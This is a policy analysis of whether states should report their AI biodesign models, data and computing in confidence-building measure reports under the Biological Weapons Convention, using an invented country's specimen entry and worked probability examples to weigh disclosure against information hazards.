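# Should states declare their AI biodesign capabilities under the Biological Weapons Convention, and to whom?

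## What do states declare under the Biological Weapons Convention, and does any of it cover AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and nearly 190 countries, known as states parties, have joined it. They have also agreed, as a political commitment outside the treaty text, to tell one another about certain laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and defensive research programs in yearly confidence-building measure (CBM) reports.

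The forms for these reports are older than most of today's AI. Biologists now use AI models to design proteins and viral genomes, which raises the question of whether a state's report should also list its biological design models, the data behind them and the computers that run them. Such a list could reassure a rival that suspects the state of developing weapons. It could also reveal the state's strengths or gaps in its defenses, and some technical details could help someone build a weapon. The benefits and risks depend largely on how much the list contains and who may read it.

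### A ban without inspectors

Article I of the treaty bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose. A state may keep a dangerous bacterium only if peaceful work, such as vaccine development or diagnostics, justifies the type and quantity. It may not have weapons or delivery equipment designed to spread the bacterium. Because the ban depends on purpose, it extends to techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972, and it covers a toxin designed with AI just as it covers one extracted from a plant. But an outsider often cannot recognize a breach by looking, because a vaccine institute and a weapons program may have the same freezers, fermenters and staff skills.

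Chemical weapons are covered by an international organization with inspectors, but the BWC has no mechanism for verifying compliance. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from this gap. States began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks halted in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing, among other things, that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That objection applies at least as strongly to a declaration entry on AI.

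The CBM system is older than the failed protocol. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, the US government suspected a military plant, and the treaty had no inspection procedure that could settle the matter. (President Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible.) Amid this mistrust, the Second Review Conference, one of the meetings states parties hold about every five years to review the treaty, created the yearly exchange in 1986. The exchange's stated aim was "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing to delegates, opens with those words. Daniel Feakes heads the Implementation Support Unit (ISU),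 the four-person UN office in Geneva that receives and distributes the reports.

He described the later history at a meeting in August 2025, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2025). Experts worked out the procedure in 1987. The Third Review Conference expanded the system in 1991, and the forms have not changed in substance since. In 2006 states parties agreed on electronic submission and a secure website, and put the newly created ISU in charge of both. In 2011 they deleted one form, on contacts between scientists, and trimmed some others. They have discussed the forms regularly since then without changing them.

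In arms control, a "declaration" often means a statement that inspectors will later check. Feakes also warned delegates that CBM reports are not declarations in that sense and are not a substitute for verification. Nobody designed them for assessing compliance. An AI entry in a CBM report would likewise be a government's statement about itself, and no official body would be responsible for checking it.

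### The six forms and the rule on access

A report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. It consists of a cover sheet and six forms, lettered A to G without D, which was deleted.

| Form | What the state reports | Where AI work could appear |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-containment laboratories (Part 1); biodefense programs and their facilities (Part 2) | In the description of a biodefense program |
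| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events due to toxins, that depart from the normal pattern | Nowhere |
| C | Its policy on publishing research results and promoting the use of knowledge | In a publication policy, if the policy extends to models |
| E | Laws and regulations on the treaty's ban, on trade in pathogens, and on biosafety and biosecurity | As a law on AI in biology, if the state counts it under biosecurity |
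| F | Past offensive and defensive programs, back to 1946 | In the history of a defensive program, some years from now |
| G | Facilities that produce licensed human vaccines | Nowhere, since design comes before production |

Form A matters most here. In Part 1, a state names its laboratories of the highest containment level, gives their size, says whether the defense ministry helps fund them, and describes their work in general terms. Part 2 covers biodefense, or work to detect, prevent or treat the effects of biological attack. States had good reason to add it in 1991, because biodefense is the peaceful activity that looks most like a forbidden one. Anyone who wants to test a vaccine or a detector against a weapon has to study the agent in that weapon.

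In Part 2, a state first declares whether it conducts any national program of biodefense research and development. If it does, it gives each program's objectives, total funding and funding sources, and summarizes the principal activities in fields including vaccines, diagnosis, detection, decontamination and studies of how pathogens cause disease. It also reports the proportion of funding that goes to contractors such as companies and universities, summarizes their work, and supplies an organization chart. It then fills in a separate sheet for every facility, governmental or private, that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the program. The sheet covers the facility's location, the laboratory floor area at each containment level, the numbers of military and civilian staff and their scientific disciplines, the funding, the publication policy, papers from the past twelve months,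 and the microorganisms and toxins under study.

The state that submits a report chooses whether to make it public or restricted. Anyone can read a public report, while the ISU puts restricted reports behind a password for states parties only. Most states choose restricted. Even then, every government that has joined the treaty, friendly or hostile, can read the report, and the rule contains no option for sharing it with only some states parties. By August 2025, more than 440 people from 126 states parties had registered for the ISU's platform, though many officials seldom open other countries' reports.

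### Biodesign models, their data and their computers

A biodesign model is an AI model that is trained on biological data and predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological designs. Proteins and genomes suit such models because biologists can write both as strings of letters, using twenty letters for the amino acids in proteins and four for the bases in DNA. In one common kind of training, developers give the model very large numbers of natural sequences with some of the letters hidden, then adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it fills the gaps well. To do this, the model has to learn patterns left by evolution. For example, a change at one position in a protein tends to accompany a change at another position that touches it when the protein folds.

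Researchers can then use the finished model to score an existing sequence, and the score is often a fair guide to whether the molecule will work. They can also have the model generate sequences that do not occur in nature and pick out the promising ones. Other models deal with shape, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure a protein folds into. All of these models produce computer files, so someone still has to make the molecule in a laboratory and test whether it does what the model predicted.

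Biodesign models differ from chatbots, which learn mainly from text, but the two have become harder to tell apart now that a general-purpose model can operate a biodesign model as a tool. An official filling in an AI entry would have to decide whether a given system counts as a biodesign model.

Much of what a biodesign model is good at depends on its training data. Many sequences are in public databases, but companies and governments also hold unpublished sequences and, above all, unpublished measurements of how particular variants behave in the laboratory. Two states could start from the same free software and end up with quite different capabilities because one had better data.

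Computing resources are the processors a project uses, mostly graphics chips running in parallel in data centers, and the time it gets on them. Engineers usually measure the computing used to train a model by the total number of arithmetic operations. Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, so a laboratory with modest equipment can download a published model and use it. A state's stock of chips is therefore a loose guide to what the state can do.

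Technology is dual-use when people can use it for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Biodesign models are a clear example, since a better understanding of how a pathogen may change is useful both to vaccine designers and to anyone who wants to change the pathogen. An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. For example, a bank that accurately describes its alarm system may reassure its customers but also help a burglar. The concept applies directly to CBM reports because their purpose is to spread true information.

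### What the present forms cover, and what they miss

Suppose a defense ministry institute trains a model to design antibodies against likely attack agents. If this is one of the program's principal activities, the state should mention it in Part 2 of Form A, and the facility's list of papers should include any that its staff published on this work. But the words "computational design of antibodies" would satisfy the form, which has no line for the model's name, the data or the computers.

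If the same institute rented time on a national supercomputer, the state would normally leave the computing center out of its report, because the center devotes only a small part of its resources to biodefense. Even if the center did belong in the report, the form would not suit it well, because states report floor area by containment level and a server hall has no containment level.

The program descriptions do not cover university groups funded by a science ministry, or drug companies spending their own money, unless they hold a biodefense contract. This is the largest omission, because many of the best-known biodesign models come from such organizations. A company developed AlphaFold, and the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, led the work on the genome model Evo 2. If a state downloaded one of the published models and ran it in a civilian laboratory, its CBM report would not show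 this, and the state would have broken no reporting rule.

The forms cover some AI work, unintentionally and only in outline, when it happens inside a declared biodefense program. They miss the rest because states designed them around sites, pathogens and staff. That made sense in 1991, since a high-containment laboratory takes years to build and stays in one place, but an AI model can be copied onto a portable drive.

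Gathering the information is also difficult in practice. The official who compiles a country's report, its national contact point, has to get the facts from other people, and according to Feakes many countries give that official no legal authority to require them. In late 2024 the ISU polled about 60 participants at a workshop for contact points. A third spent more than two weeks preparing the report. Thirty-nine percent had only a basic knowledge of the task and wanted more guidance, and a further 10 percent did not feel comfortable with it at all. The sample is small, and Feakes did not claim that it was representative. If declarations covered AI, these officials would have to ask software companies and computing centers about their models, as well as asking ministries about their laboratories.

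Participation is improving. The ISU received a record 113 reports in 2024 and already had 102 by mid-August 2025, and the number of states parties that had never submitted one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The study *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, which draws on interviews with 38 members of BWC delegations and 15 independent experts, identifies doubts about whether reports are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many reports. Higher participation does not fix these weaknesses, and a new AI section would have them from the start.

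### What states have proposed

The Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention is, for now, where states parties could change the forms. The Ninth Review Conference set it up in 2022, and it has met since 2023 to negotiate recommendations on seven topics, with confidence-building and transparency as one of them and verification as another. It decides by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a text.

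No state party appears to have submitted a working paper proposing an AI entry in CBM reports. States have proposed other additions, and the August 2025 debate, in the same United Nations transcript as Feakes's presentation, gives a fair picture of how far apart they are.

Ireland came closest to the subject when its delegate asked for forms that capture technological developments. The delegate noted that fourteen years had passed since the last revision and supported a systematic review every five years, or sooner if needed. Switzerland wanted to examine each form in detail, amend it where necessary and consider new ones. It also wanted this work coordinated with the verification talks, since some CBMs might one day become legally binding declarations. Neither delegation mentioned AI models in this context, but a review like the ones they described is the obvious way an AI entry could be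 added to the forms.

Russia proposed an addition to Part 2 of Form A, covering military medical and biological activities that states parties carry out in other countries, and had circulated a paper on this in December 2024. Russia has for years accused the United States of running military biological work in laboratories abroad, notably in Ukraine, and the United States denies it. A state can therefore use a new form to press an accusation, and delegations that see it that way will resist it, even if the heading sounds reasonable. An AI entry could meet the same resistance if the first state to sponsor it had a known grievance against another state's AI program.

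Iran asked for the deletion of a sentence in the draft under discussion that would have created a process for updating the forms. Its delegate argued that updating already happens in practice and needs no new mechanism, but nobody had updated the forms in fourteen years. Another paragraph would have had the ISU compile factual information on CBM submissions, and Iran wanted it made clear that this did not include material from outside the reports. That limit matters for AI because developers publish a good deal about their models, and an ISU confined to what governments submit could not compare a state's AI entry with the public record.

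Recommendations from experts and non-governmental organizations have no formal standing until a state party takes them up. Judging by the Working Group side events that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists on its August 2026 page, AI is a step behind mirror biology in making its way into the reports. Panama and Peru joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in an event on mirror biology, the still largely hypothetical construction of organisms from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and the announcement named confidence-building measures (CBMs) as one possible way of tracking such work. Two days later, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, held an event on AI at which people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed delegates on what current systems can do in biology. No state co-hosted that event, and its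 announcement left open how the BWC might respond.

### The American plan for AI-assisted verification

In the one prominent state proposal to connect AI with the BWC, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by building an AI verification system. He gave no technical details. The plan would use AI to monitor compliance, but it did not oblige states to disclose their own AI models.

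The United States followed it up in August 2026 with a side event, held jointly with Germany, on AI tools for implementing the treaty. The announcement distinguished practical near-term applications from more ambitious ones that must wait for more mature models and more of the data needed for useful analysis. The CBM reports could supply some of that data. The ISU holds more than 2,300 of them going back to 1987, in six languages and mostly password-protected. Software that could compare them all would let analysts study the full set for the first time. It would also make any new entry more useful, both to those seeking reassurance and to those gathering intelligence.

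It is not clear how far the United States intends to go. At the same session, its delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie.

### The text of August 2026

By 2025 the Working Group had moved from general debate to drafting. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, provided for a process to review the CBMs, open to all interested states parties and beginning at the Tenth Review Conference. They would discuss changes to the existing forms and possible new ones, "including but not limited to the proposals already made", and would repeat the review once in every five-year cycle. The draft also encouraged voluntary transparency measures, with an online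 platform for the lessons learned from them. The main example is peer review, in which a state invites others to assess part of how it carries out the treaty. The draft's recommendations on CBMs did not name AI, and those on science and technology referred only to "emerging and converging technologies".

Procedural deadlocks at the end of 2025 kept states from adopting that draft, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the negotiation continued into 2026. When the ninth session opened on 17 August, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, spoke about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. In that day's dispute over CBMs, which did not concern AI, Russia pressed for wording requiring states to consider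 proposals already made, such as its own on laboratories abroad.

Peru took on the job of finding a compromise and presented one on the last morning, 21 August. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Peru had added a reference to one proposal for CBMs to a first paragraph that delegations had already largely accepted. A second paragraph gathered other elements from the week's discussion, and the last covered transparency measures and exercises. Peru did not name the proposal in the meeting. It was probably the Russian one, given Monday's argument, but this is a guess. The United States and Iran both asked for more time. Australia did too in the afternoon, but then withdrew its request. The chair then declared the text, paragraph 13, agreed, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

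The ISU circulated the result on 27 August as draft Rev.7. Delegates had the wording on a screen and nobody read it aloud, so the public record of the debate contains Peru's outline but no quotation from the text. The outline does not mention AI. It also does not show whether negotiators kept the October draft's five-yearly review, which would matter most for an AI entry.

The agreement is also provisional. Delegates mark accepted passages in green, and green text is agreed *ad referendum*, which means that states accept it on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they don't, CBW Events explains, no state has to stand by the passages it accepted. By the ISU's count, 93.5 percent of the draft was green or had informal agreement when the session closed. The remainder includes some of the hardest material. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep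 Up*, an assessment from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, singles out the long-running dispute over export controls on biological materials and technology. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the conference that created the Working Group, told delegates that without an agreement the whole process risked imploding.

The Working Group's tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of states parties for 14–16 December. If both go well, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 could take up the forms. Adding an AI entry would require a state to propose it there and no other state to object. If states put it off, they could return to it at the following review conference, due around 2032.

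A state that wants to report on its AI work doesn't need to wait for any of this. Russia told the Working Group in 2025 that it already includes more information in its CBM reports than the forms require. Any other government could do the same by attaching a page on its biodesign models to next April's report, and could decide for itself whether to make that report public or restricted.

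## What would an AI entry say, and how much of it is already public?

If a government added a page on its biodesign models to its next CBM report, the page could include as little as an institute's name or as much as the results of the institute's own tests. How much other countries learned would depend on what the government included and on what they could already find in scientific papers, budgets and public catalogues of AI models.

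### The specimen entry

The table shows a specimen entry, a declaration written at five levels of detail. The country (Arvenia), the institute and all the figures are made up. The levels are cumulative, so a state that declares at level 3 also gives everything in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Program and institution | The Arvenian Institute for Health Protection runs a program that develops and uses biodesign models. |
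| 2. Purpose, budget and staff | The program designs antibodies and vaccines against natural outbreaks and biological attack. Last year it spent 14 million euros, 40 percent of it from the defense ministry, and had 38 staff, six of them military. |
| 3. Models and computing | The staff use a published protein model, which they have adapted for antibodies, and a genome model that they trained themselves. They own 64 graphics processors and used 200,000 processor-hours on the national supercomputer. |
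| 4. Data and organisms | Both models learned from public databases. The antibody model also learned from 30,000 unpublished measurements of how well antibodies bind to influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The institute left viruses that infect humans out of the genome model's data. |
| 5. Test results and weaknesses | Given two antibodies it had not seen before, the antibody model picked the stronger binder 81 percent of the time for influenza viruses but only 58 percent for coronaviruses. Guessing would score 50 percent. |

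Levels 1 and 2 resemble what Part 2 of Form A already covers for a biodefense program. Level 3 is the first that would need new questions. Level 5 has no counterpart in the forms, which cover what a laboratory works on but not how well the work is going.

No level of declaration includes model weights, biological sequences or laboratory protocols. Publishing the weights would give the model away. This boundary has some international support. The INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of unofficial meetings of experts from the United States, China and other countries, lists model weights and sensitive biological data among the things to protect from theft and misuse. Its endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety center, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the British company Ailurus. The text doesn't discuss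 CBM reports, but declaring weights would clearly go against it.

### Marginal information

The marginal information in an entry is what a reader learns from it that wasn't already available to them. A single sentence can contain more of it than a long entry.

Suppose a foreign analyst has read a conference abstract and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Arvenian institute has trained its own genome model. Suppose also that Arvenia would declare such a model 90 percent of the time if it had one and 5 percent of the time if it didn't. In 100 cases like this, the analyst should expect 54 true declarations (90 percent of 60) and two false ones (5 percent of 40). If Arvenia declares a model, the chance that it exists is therefore 54 in 56, or about 96 percent. A second analyst, who had seen a paper describing the model and already put the chance at 95 percent, would move to a little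 over 99 percent. The first analyst learns much more from the same declaration. If Arvenia were equally likely to declare a model whether or not it had one, neither analyst would learn anything.

The estimates below assume a diligent reader who has only public sources. A rival's intelligence service will usually know more already, so it would learn less from an entry. A small foreign ministry with no analyst to spare may learn more, because its staff may not have seen facts already published in journals. A reader might also combine several entries to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. That possibility matters most for biodefense and needs separate treatment.

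The information available also changes over time. In *Panelists' Recommendations*, Nelson proposes to BWC delegates a trial in which states use AI to search open sources and trade data for signs of simulated non-compliance. If such tools work well, any government could assemble much of levels 1 to 3 itself, and an entry at those levels would add less than it does today.

### Institutions, budgets and staff

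Some governments have already announced programs much like the invented one. Under GUIDE, a US Department of Defense program, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California use AI and simulation to design antibodies. In 2024, they and their partners described a redesigned COVID-19 antibody in *Nature*. That August, officials dedicated a biodefense supercomputer at the laboratory with the same architecture as El Capitan, the laboratory's supercomputer for nuclear weapons work. An attentive reader would learn nothing new from a level 1 declaration of this program, and some of the level 3 information is also public.

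National strategies are much vaguer. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, mentions America's AI Action Plan, which proposes defensive measures, and the United Kingdom's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which prioritizes chemical and biological defense. China's 2022 bioeconomy plan calls for combining biotechnology with information technology. Documents like these show that a government cares about the field, but usually not which institute is building models. An entry at level 1 would add that information, unless the institute's scientists had already named it on their papers.

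Sometimes little is public about a program beyond its existence. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast, the former US official Steph Guerra says she built up the government's capacity at NIST, the federal standards agency, to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Her remark amounts to a level 1 disclosure for a testing program, but it gives no budget or headcount, so a level 2 disclosure would add information.

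For a declared biodefense program, most of level 2 is already in Form A. UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* page links to the public reports, which have included American and British ones. The forms leave out how much of the money and how many of the people go to AI. National budgets seldom show this either, because a ministry's budget line for health security or defense research covers freezers and fieldwork along with software.

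Procurement notices and job advertisements can narrow it down. All three governments publish many of their tenders, except for secret purchases. A tender for graphics processors lists the buyer, the quantity and the delivery date, but rarely shows what the buyer will train on them. An advertisement for a protein-modeling specialist is often more useful, because the employer has to describe the work to attract the right people. For an openly run institute, then, level 2 would mostly replace the reader's estimate with a declared figure.

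### Models and computers

At level 3 the public record is surprisingly good, thanks largely to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in April 2026, catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. An earlier version, described in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, had a little over 360. To build the new catalogue, the researchers searched academic databases and used language models to screen the roughly 34,000 results and extract details from the papers. People checked the entries for 72 notable models in full.

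The catalogue lists each model's name, size, training data, computing and openness where the papers report them, which is more than level 3 requires. Most of the models come from the United States and China. Among the largest are Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters (weights), and a model in the Chinese company BioMap's xTrimo family, with 100 billion. A level 3 declaration covering only these models would add nothing about the models themselves.

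The specimen's antibody model is adapted from a published one, which is common. Epoch AI found that developers had built 253 of the 1,196 models by further training an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Of those, 58 started from ESM-2, a family of protein models that anyone can download. Even without the entry, a reader could have guessed that Arvenia had adapted a published protein model.

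Less is public about computing. Epoch AI has estimates for only a small subset of the models it tracks, and these run from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A reader could use the specimen's 200,000 processor-hours to place Arvenia in that range. That is 720 million seconds, and if each processor manages about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a rough figure for recent chips), the institute could have done about 7 × 10²² operations on the supercomputer, which is near the top of the range. Some national computing centers publish the hours they grant to each project, but a reader without such a list could get the number only from the entry.

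It's less clear how useful the computing figure would be. Epoch AI gives computing less attention in biology than in its other work, because progress in biology seems to depend more on data availability and quality. Level 3 figures would also be out of date, because a model that the institute finished in January 2026 would first appear in the report due in April 2027. Nelson contrasts the weeks AI developers need for an update with the years BWC diplomacy takes.

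### Training data and organisms

For published models, much of level 4 is public too. Epoch AI found information on training data for 1,009 models and reports that developers had shared the data itself for 46 percent. The most common source was the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures, which 159 models used. UniProt, a database of protein sequences, was used by 93, and GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences used mainly for models of pathogens, by 38.

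Developers sometimes also publish what they left out of their training data. The Arc Institute removed certain viral sequences from the data for Evo 2 as a precaution, and the company EvolutionaryScale filtered pathogen-related sequences out of the data for the open-weights version of its protein model ESM3. Both exclusions are public, so if the institute in the specimen had published its genome model, the line about excluded data would be familiar to anyone who follows the field.

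The 30,000 unpublished antibody measurements, by contrast, are in no catalogue, and they are the main reason the institute's model might do better than the free one it started from. If data is what limits progress, a rival would learn more about Arvenia's capability from the entry's one sentence about them than from all of level 3.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that many tools and datasets at drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, while those from universities and research institutes are more often open. The jump in marginal information at level 4 therefore has little to do with military secrecy. A civilian vaccine company would show the same jump, and it might object just as strongly to the state describing its data to foreign governments.

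### Test results and weaknesses

Anyone who can run a model can test it. Epoch AI found that 58 percent of models have open code for running them and 23 percent have open weights, while 3.8 percent are available only through a programming interface that the developer controls. Outsiders use this access, or the published papers, to assess models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, compares ESM3's capabilities with the steps that lead to biological harm and argues on that basis that EU rules should cover the model.

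Level 5 could add to what is known about an open model, because few people have run the tests that matter for security. Only 2.3 percent of the models in the catalogue come with any risk-related evaluation from their developers, and 68 percent of the models that do are general-purpose chatbots. Papers report how accurately a model predicts protein structures or the effects of mutations, but much less about where it fails, since nobody has to publish a weakness. A government laboratory that had tested an open model carefully could therefore reveal something new, even if the model had been online for years.

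The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* is the nearest thing to a public rating. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in a set of webinar slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools, including 890 from searching the literature, 196 from asking experts and 45 from targeted searches. They judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities and picked 57 of those for full assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

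RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated each of 57 AI biological tools on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score. It classed 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that 61.5 percent of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. Because these eight tools are already public, a state that declared its use of one would reveal only that its scientists had chosen it.

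The index does not name the 57 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper without peer review, interprets this as a deliberate precaution against an information hazard, which seems right. Almost every tool on the list has its own paper or website, presumably with its developers' names on it, but the public does not have the experts' judgment about which few are most worrying. That judgment would save a malicious reader a good deal of searching.

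Although the names were withheld, Manlangit and colleagues assembled a substitute list from public data. They took 361 protein engineering models from Epoch AI's data and assigned 103 of them to a country by the corresponding author's address, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. They call the result a proxy, and it has obvious gaps. The data did not include ProteinMPNN, one of the most widely used protein design tools. The list also contains no risk scores, so the sensitive part of the index stayed private. The hackathon team also withheld its own files linking tools to risks.

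Epoch AI publishes its catalogue without the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request. RAND plans a continuously updated successor to the index, with summaries on a public website and detailed assessments only for trusted governments. Both organizations make descriptions of models public and restrict assessments of their dangers or safeguards, which puts the line between public and restricted information somewhere between levels 4 and 5 on the specimen's scale. But they were dealing with models whose developers had already published, so their practice is a poor guide to whether Arvenia should mention its 30,000 unpublished measurements.

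### Models that nobody has published

Epoch AI finds models for its catalogue through scientific papers, and it acknowledges that it has little insight into what biotechnology and drug companies develop in-house. Its search would also miss models from a state laboratory that doesn't publish. Even for published models, the catalogue has institutional and geographic information on only about 72 percent. If an institute doesn't appear on such a list, that is weak evidence that it has no models.

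A declaration would reveal least about an openly published model and most about a classified program. If a university group has published its genome model's weights and code, with a paper on the training data, levels 1, 3 and 4 of its government's declaration would repeat the paper. Level 2 would add only a budget figure of interest to very few people, and level 5 might contain something new. If a military institute runs a classified program and nobody outside knows that it trains models at all, level 1 would already be a disclosure, probably the most important of the five. Each further level would give outsiders details they couldn't have found in public sources.

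Many cases lie in between. Google DeepMind has described AlphaProteo, its model for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the tools open only to selected researchers. Outsiders know that it exists and roughly what it does, but they largely have to trust Google DeepMind's account of how well it performs. A state institute that publishes its successes in journals but not its data or failures is similar. I expect most biodefense programs in open societies to look like this, with little left to reveal at the first two levels and a good deal at the last two.

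An AI entry is awkward to design because declaring is easiest for programs about which readers would learn the least, while those they would learn the most about have the strongest reasons to stay out.

### When the fact is already out

Governments act as if a state can lose something by declaring what newspapers or foreign analysts have already reported, and courts have sometimes agreed with them.

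In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the US Supreme Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from giving evidence about a secret CIA prison in Poland, even though journalists had reported on the prison for years and the European Court of Human Rights had concluded in 2014 that it existed. The Supreme Court reasoned that press reports and foreign judgments might be mistaken, but confirmation from insiders would leave practically no doubt. Such confirmation could also damage the trust of foreign intelligence services that had cooperated expecting secrecy.

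The first of those reasons follows from the same arithmetic as the case of the two analysts. Confirmation is worth most when the earlier reports were shaky or contradicted one another.

The second reason is that people can do more with a fact once a government has confirmed it. Arvenia's foreign ministry can ignore a magazine article about the country's genome model, or say that it doesn't comment on speculation, but it can't easily do that with Arvenia's own CBM report. Opposition politicians can ask the minister about the program, a rival state can quote the entry in Geneva, and a company that supplied data in confidence may no longer be able to deny its part in the work.

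Once a state confirms some capabilities, readers can also draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny any report, even a false one, because if they denied the false ones, people would take a refusal to comment on the others as confirmation. Yearly declarations make that policy hard to maintain. If Arvenia listed its genome model for three years and omitted it in the fourth, readers would wonder whether the institute had abandoned the model or moved it somewhere that Arvenia does not declare.

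## When would a declaration reassure a rival?

Reassurance is the main argument for adding AI to CBM reports. Suppose that Arvenia's neighbor Belmark (also invented) suspects the Arvenian institute of using its biodesign models to develop weapons. Arvenia attaches the specimen entry to its next report and hopes that Belmark will worry less. This works only if four things are true:

1. Belmark is uncertain about the program, so new information could change its mind.
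2. Somebody in Belmark reads the entry.
3. A peaceful Arvenia would be more likely than a hostile one to file such an entry.
4. Belmark revises its estimate to match, and by enough to affect what it does.

### Is the rival uncertain, and does it read the report?

Rivals that make accusations are not always uncertain about the facts. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* mentions two recent disputes, one of which did involve uncertainty. In 2024, satellite images showed a major expansion of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historic links to weapons work. Foreign governments were unsure what the new buildings were for, and an honest, detailed account from Russia might have helped them find out.

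The other dispute is over Russia's allegations about American-backed work in Ukraine. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, reports that when the UN Security Council discussed the allegations in 2022, representatives of other countries accused Russia of spreading disinformation. If those representatives were right, no American or Ukrainian declaration could have settled the dispute, because Russia wasn't looking for an answer. A declaration might still have helped third countries decide whom to believe.

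A rival may also worry about something the forms don't cover. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of using an aircraft to spread a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*. States parties later argued about whether the treaty covers insects. A fuller list of American laboratories would have done little to reassure Cuba.

Some evidence suggests that few officials regularly read one another's reports. The ISU asked national contact points about this in a late 2024 poll, and about 60 people answered. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), 29 percent never looked at other states' reports, 30 percent hardly did, 34 percent did sometimes and 7 percent, or about four people, did regularly.

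However, the ISU's poll did not cover Belmark's likely readers, who are intelligence analysts and arms control officials. Of those who answered, 42 percent had been contributing to their country's reports for only one or two years.

Interviewees in the Johns Hopkins study *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* said that even well-resourced governments read the reports selectively. A government may choose those from neighbors, states with similar capabilities, or states it suspects of prohibited work. Arvenia is both a neighbor and a suspect, so Belmark probably reads its report. Low readership matters more for governments that have no particular suspicion and want a general picture. Language is another obstacle for them. One interviewee recalled estimates that manually translating all the reports would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the BWC's annual budget.

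### How far one entry moves a belief

Suppose Belmark's analysts start by putting the chance that the program is hostile at 20 percent. They think a peaceful state would file a plausible AI entry 80 percent of the time and a hostile state 60 percent of the time, because a hostile state wants to look peaceful but sometimes decides that silence is safer. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

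In 1,000 cases like this, 800 programs would be peaceful and 200 would be hostile. The table shows how many peaceful and hostile programs the analysts should expect for each observation they might make.

| What Belmark sees | Peaceful programs | Hostile programs | Updated belief that the program is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry that nobody can check | 640 | 120 | 16% |
| No entry | 160 | 80 | 33% |
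| An entry that passes a check | 640 | 40 | 6% |

The unchecked entry lowers the belief only from 20 to about 16 percent, because most hostile states file one too. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two filing rates, here 4 to 3. At equal rates the belief would stay at 20 percent, however long and detailed the entry was.

Failing to file has a larger effect. A hostile state fails to file twice as often as a peaceful one, so a missing entry raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile to about 33 percent. Once most states file an AI entry, filing one does little to reassure a rival, but omitting it looks suspicious. A peaceful government that had nobody to write the entry would also look suspicious.

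If only 10 percent of peaceful states and 5 percent of hostile ones filed in the first few years of a voluntary scheme, silence would barely change a rival's belief that a state was hostile (to 21 percent), but filing would lower it to 11 percent. Early filers would therefore reassure rivals more, provided that hostile states really did hold back, but a state with a lot to hide might instead hurry to be among the first to file.

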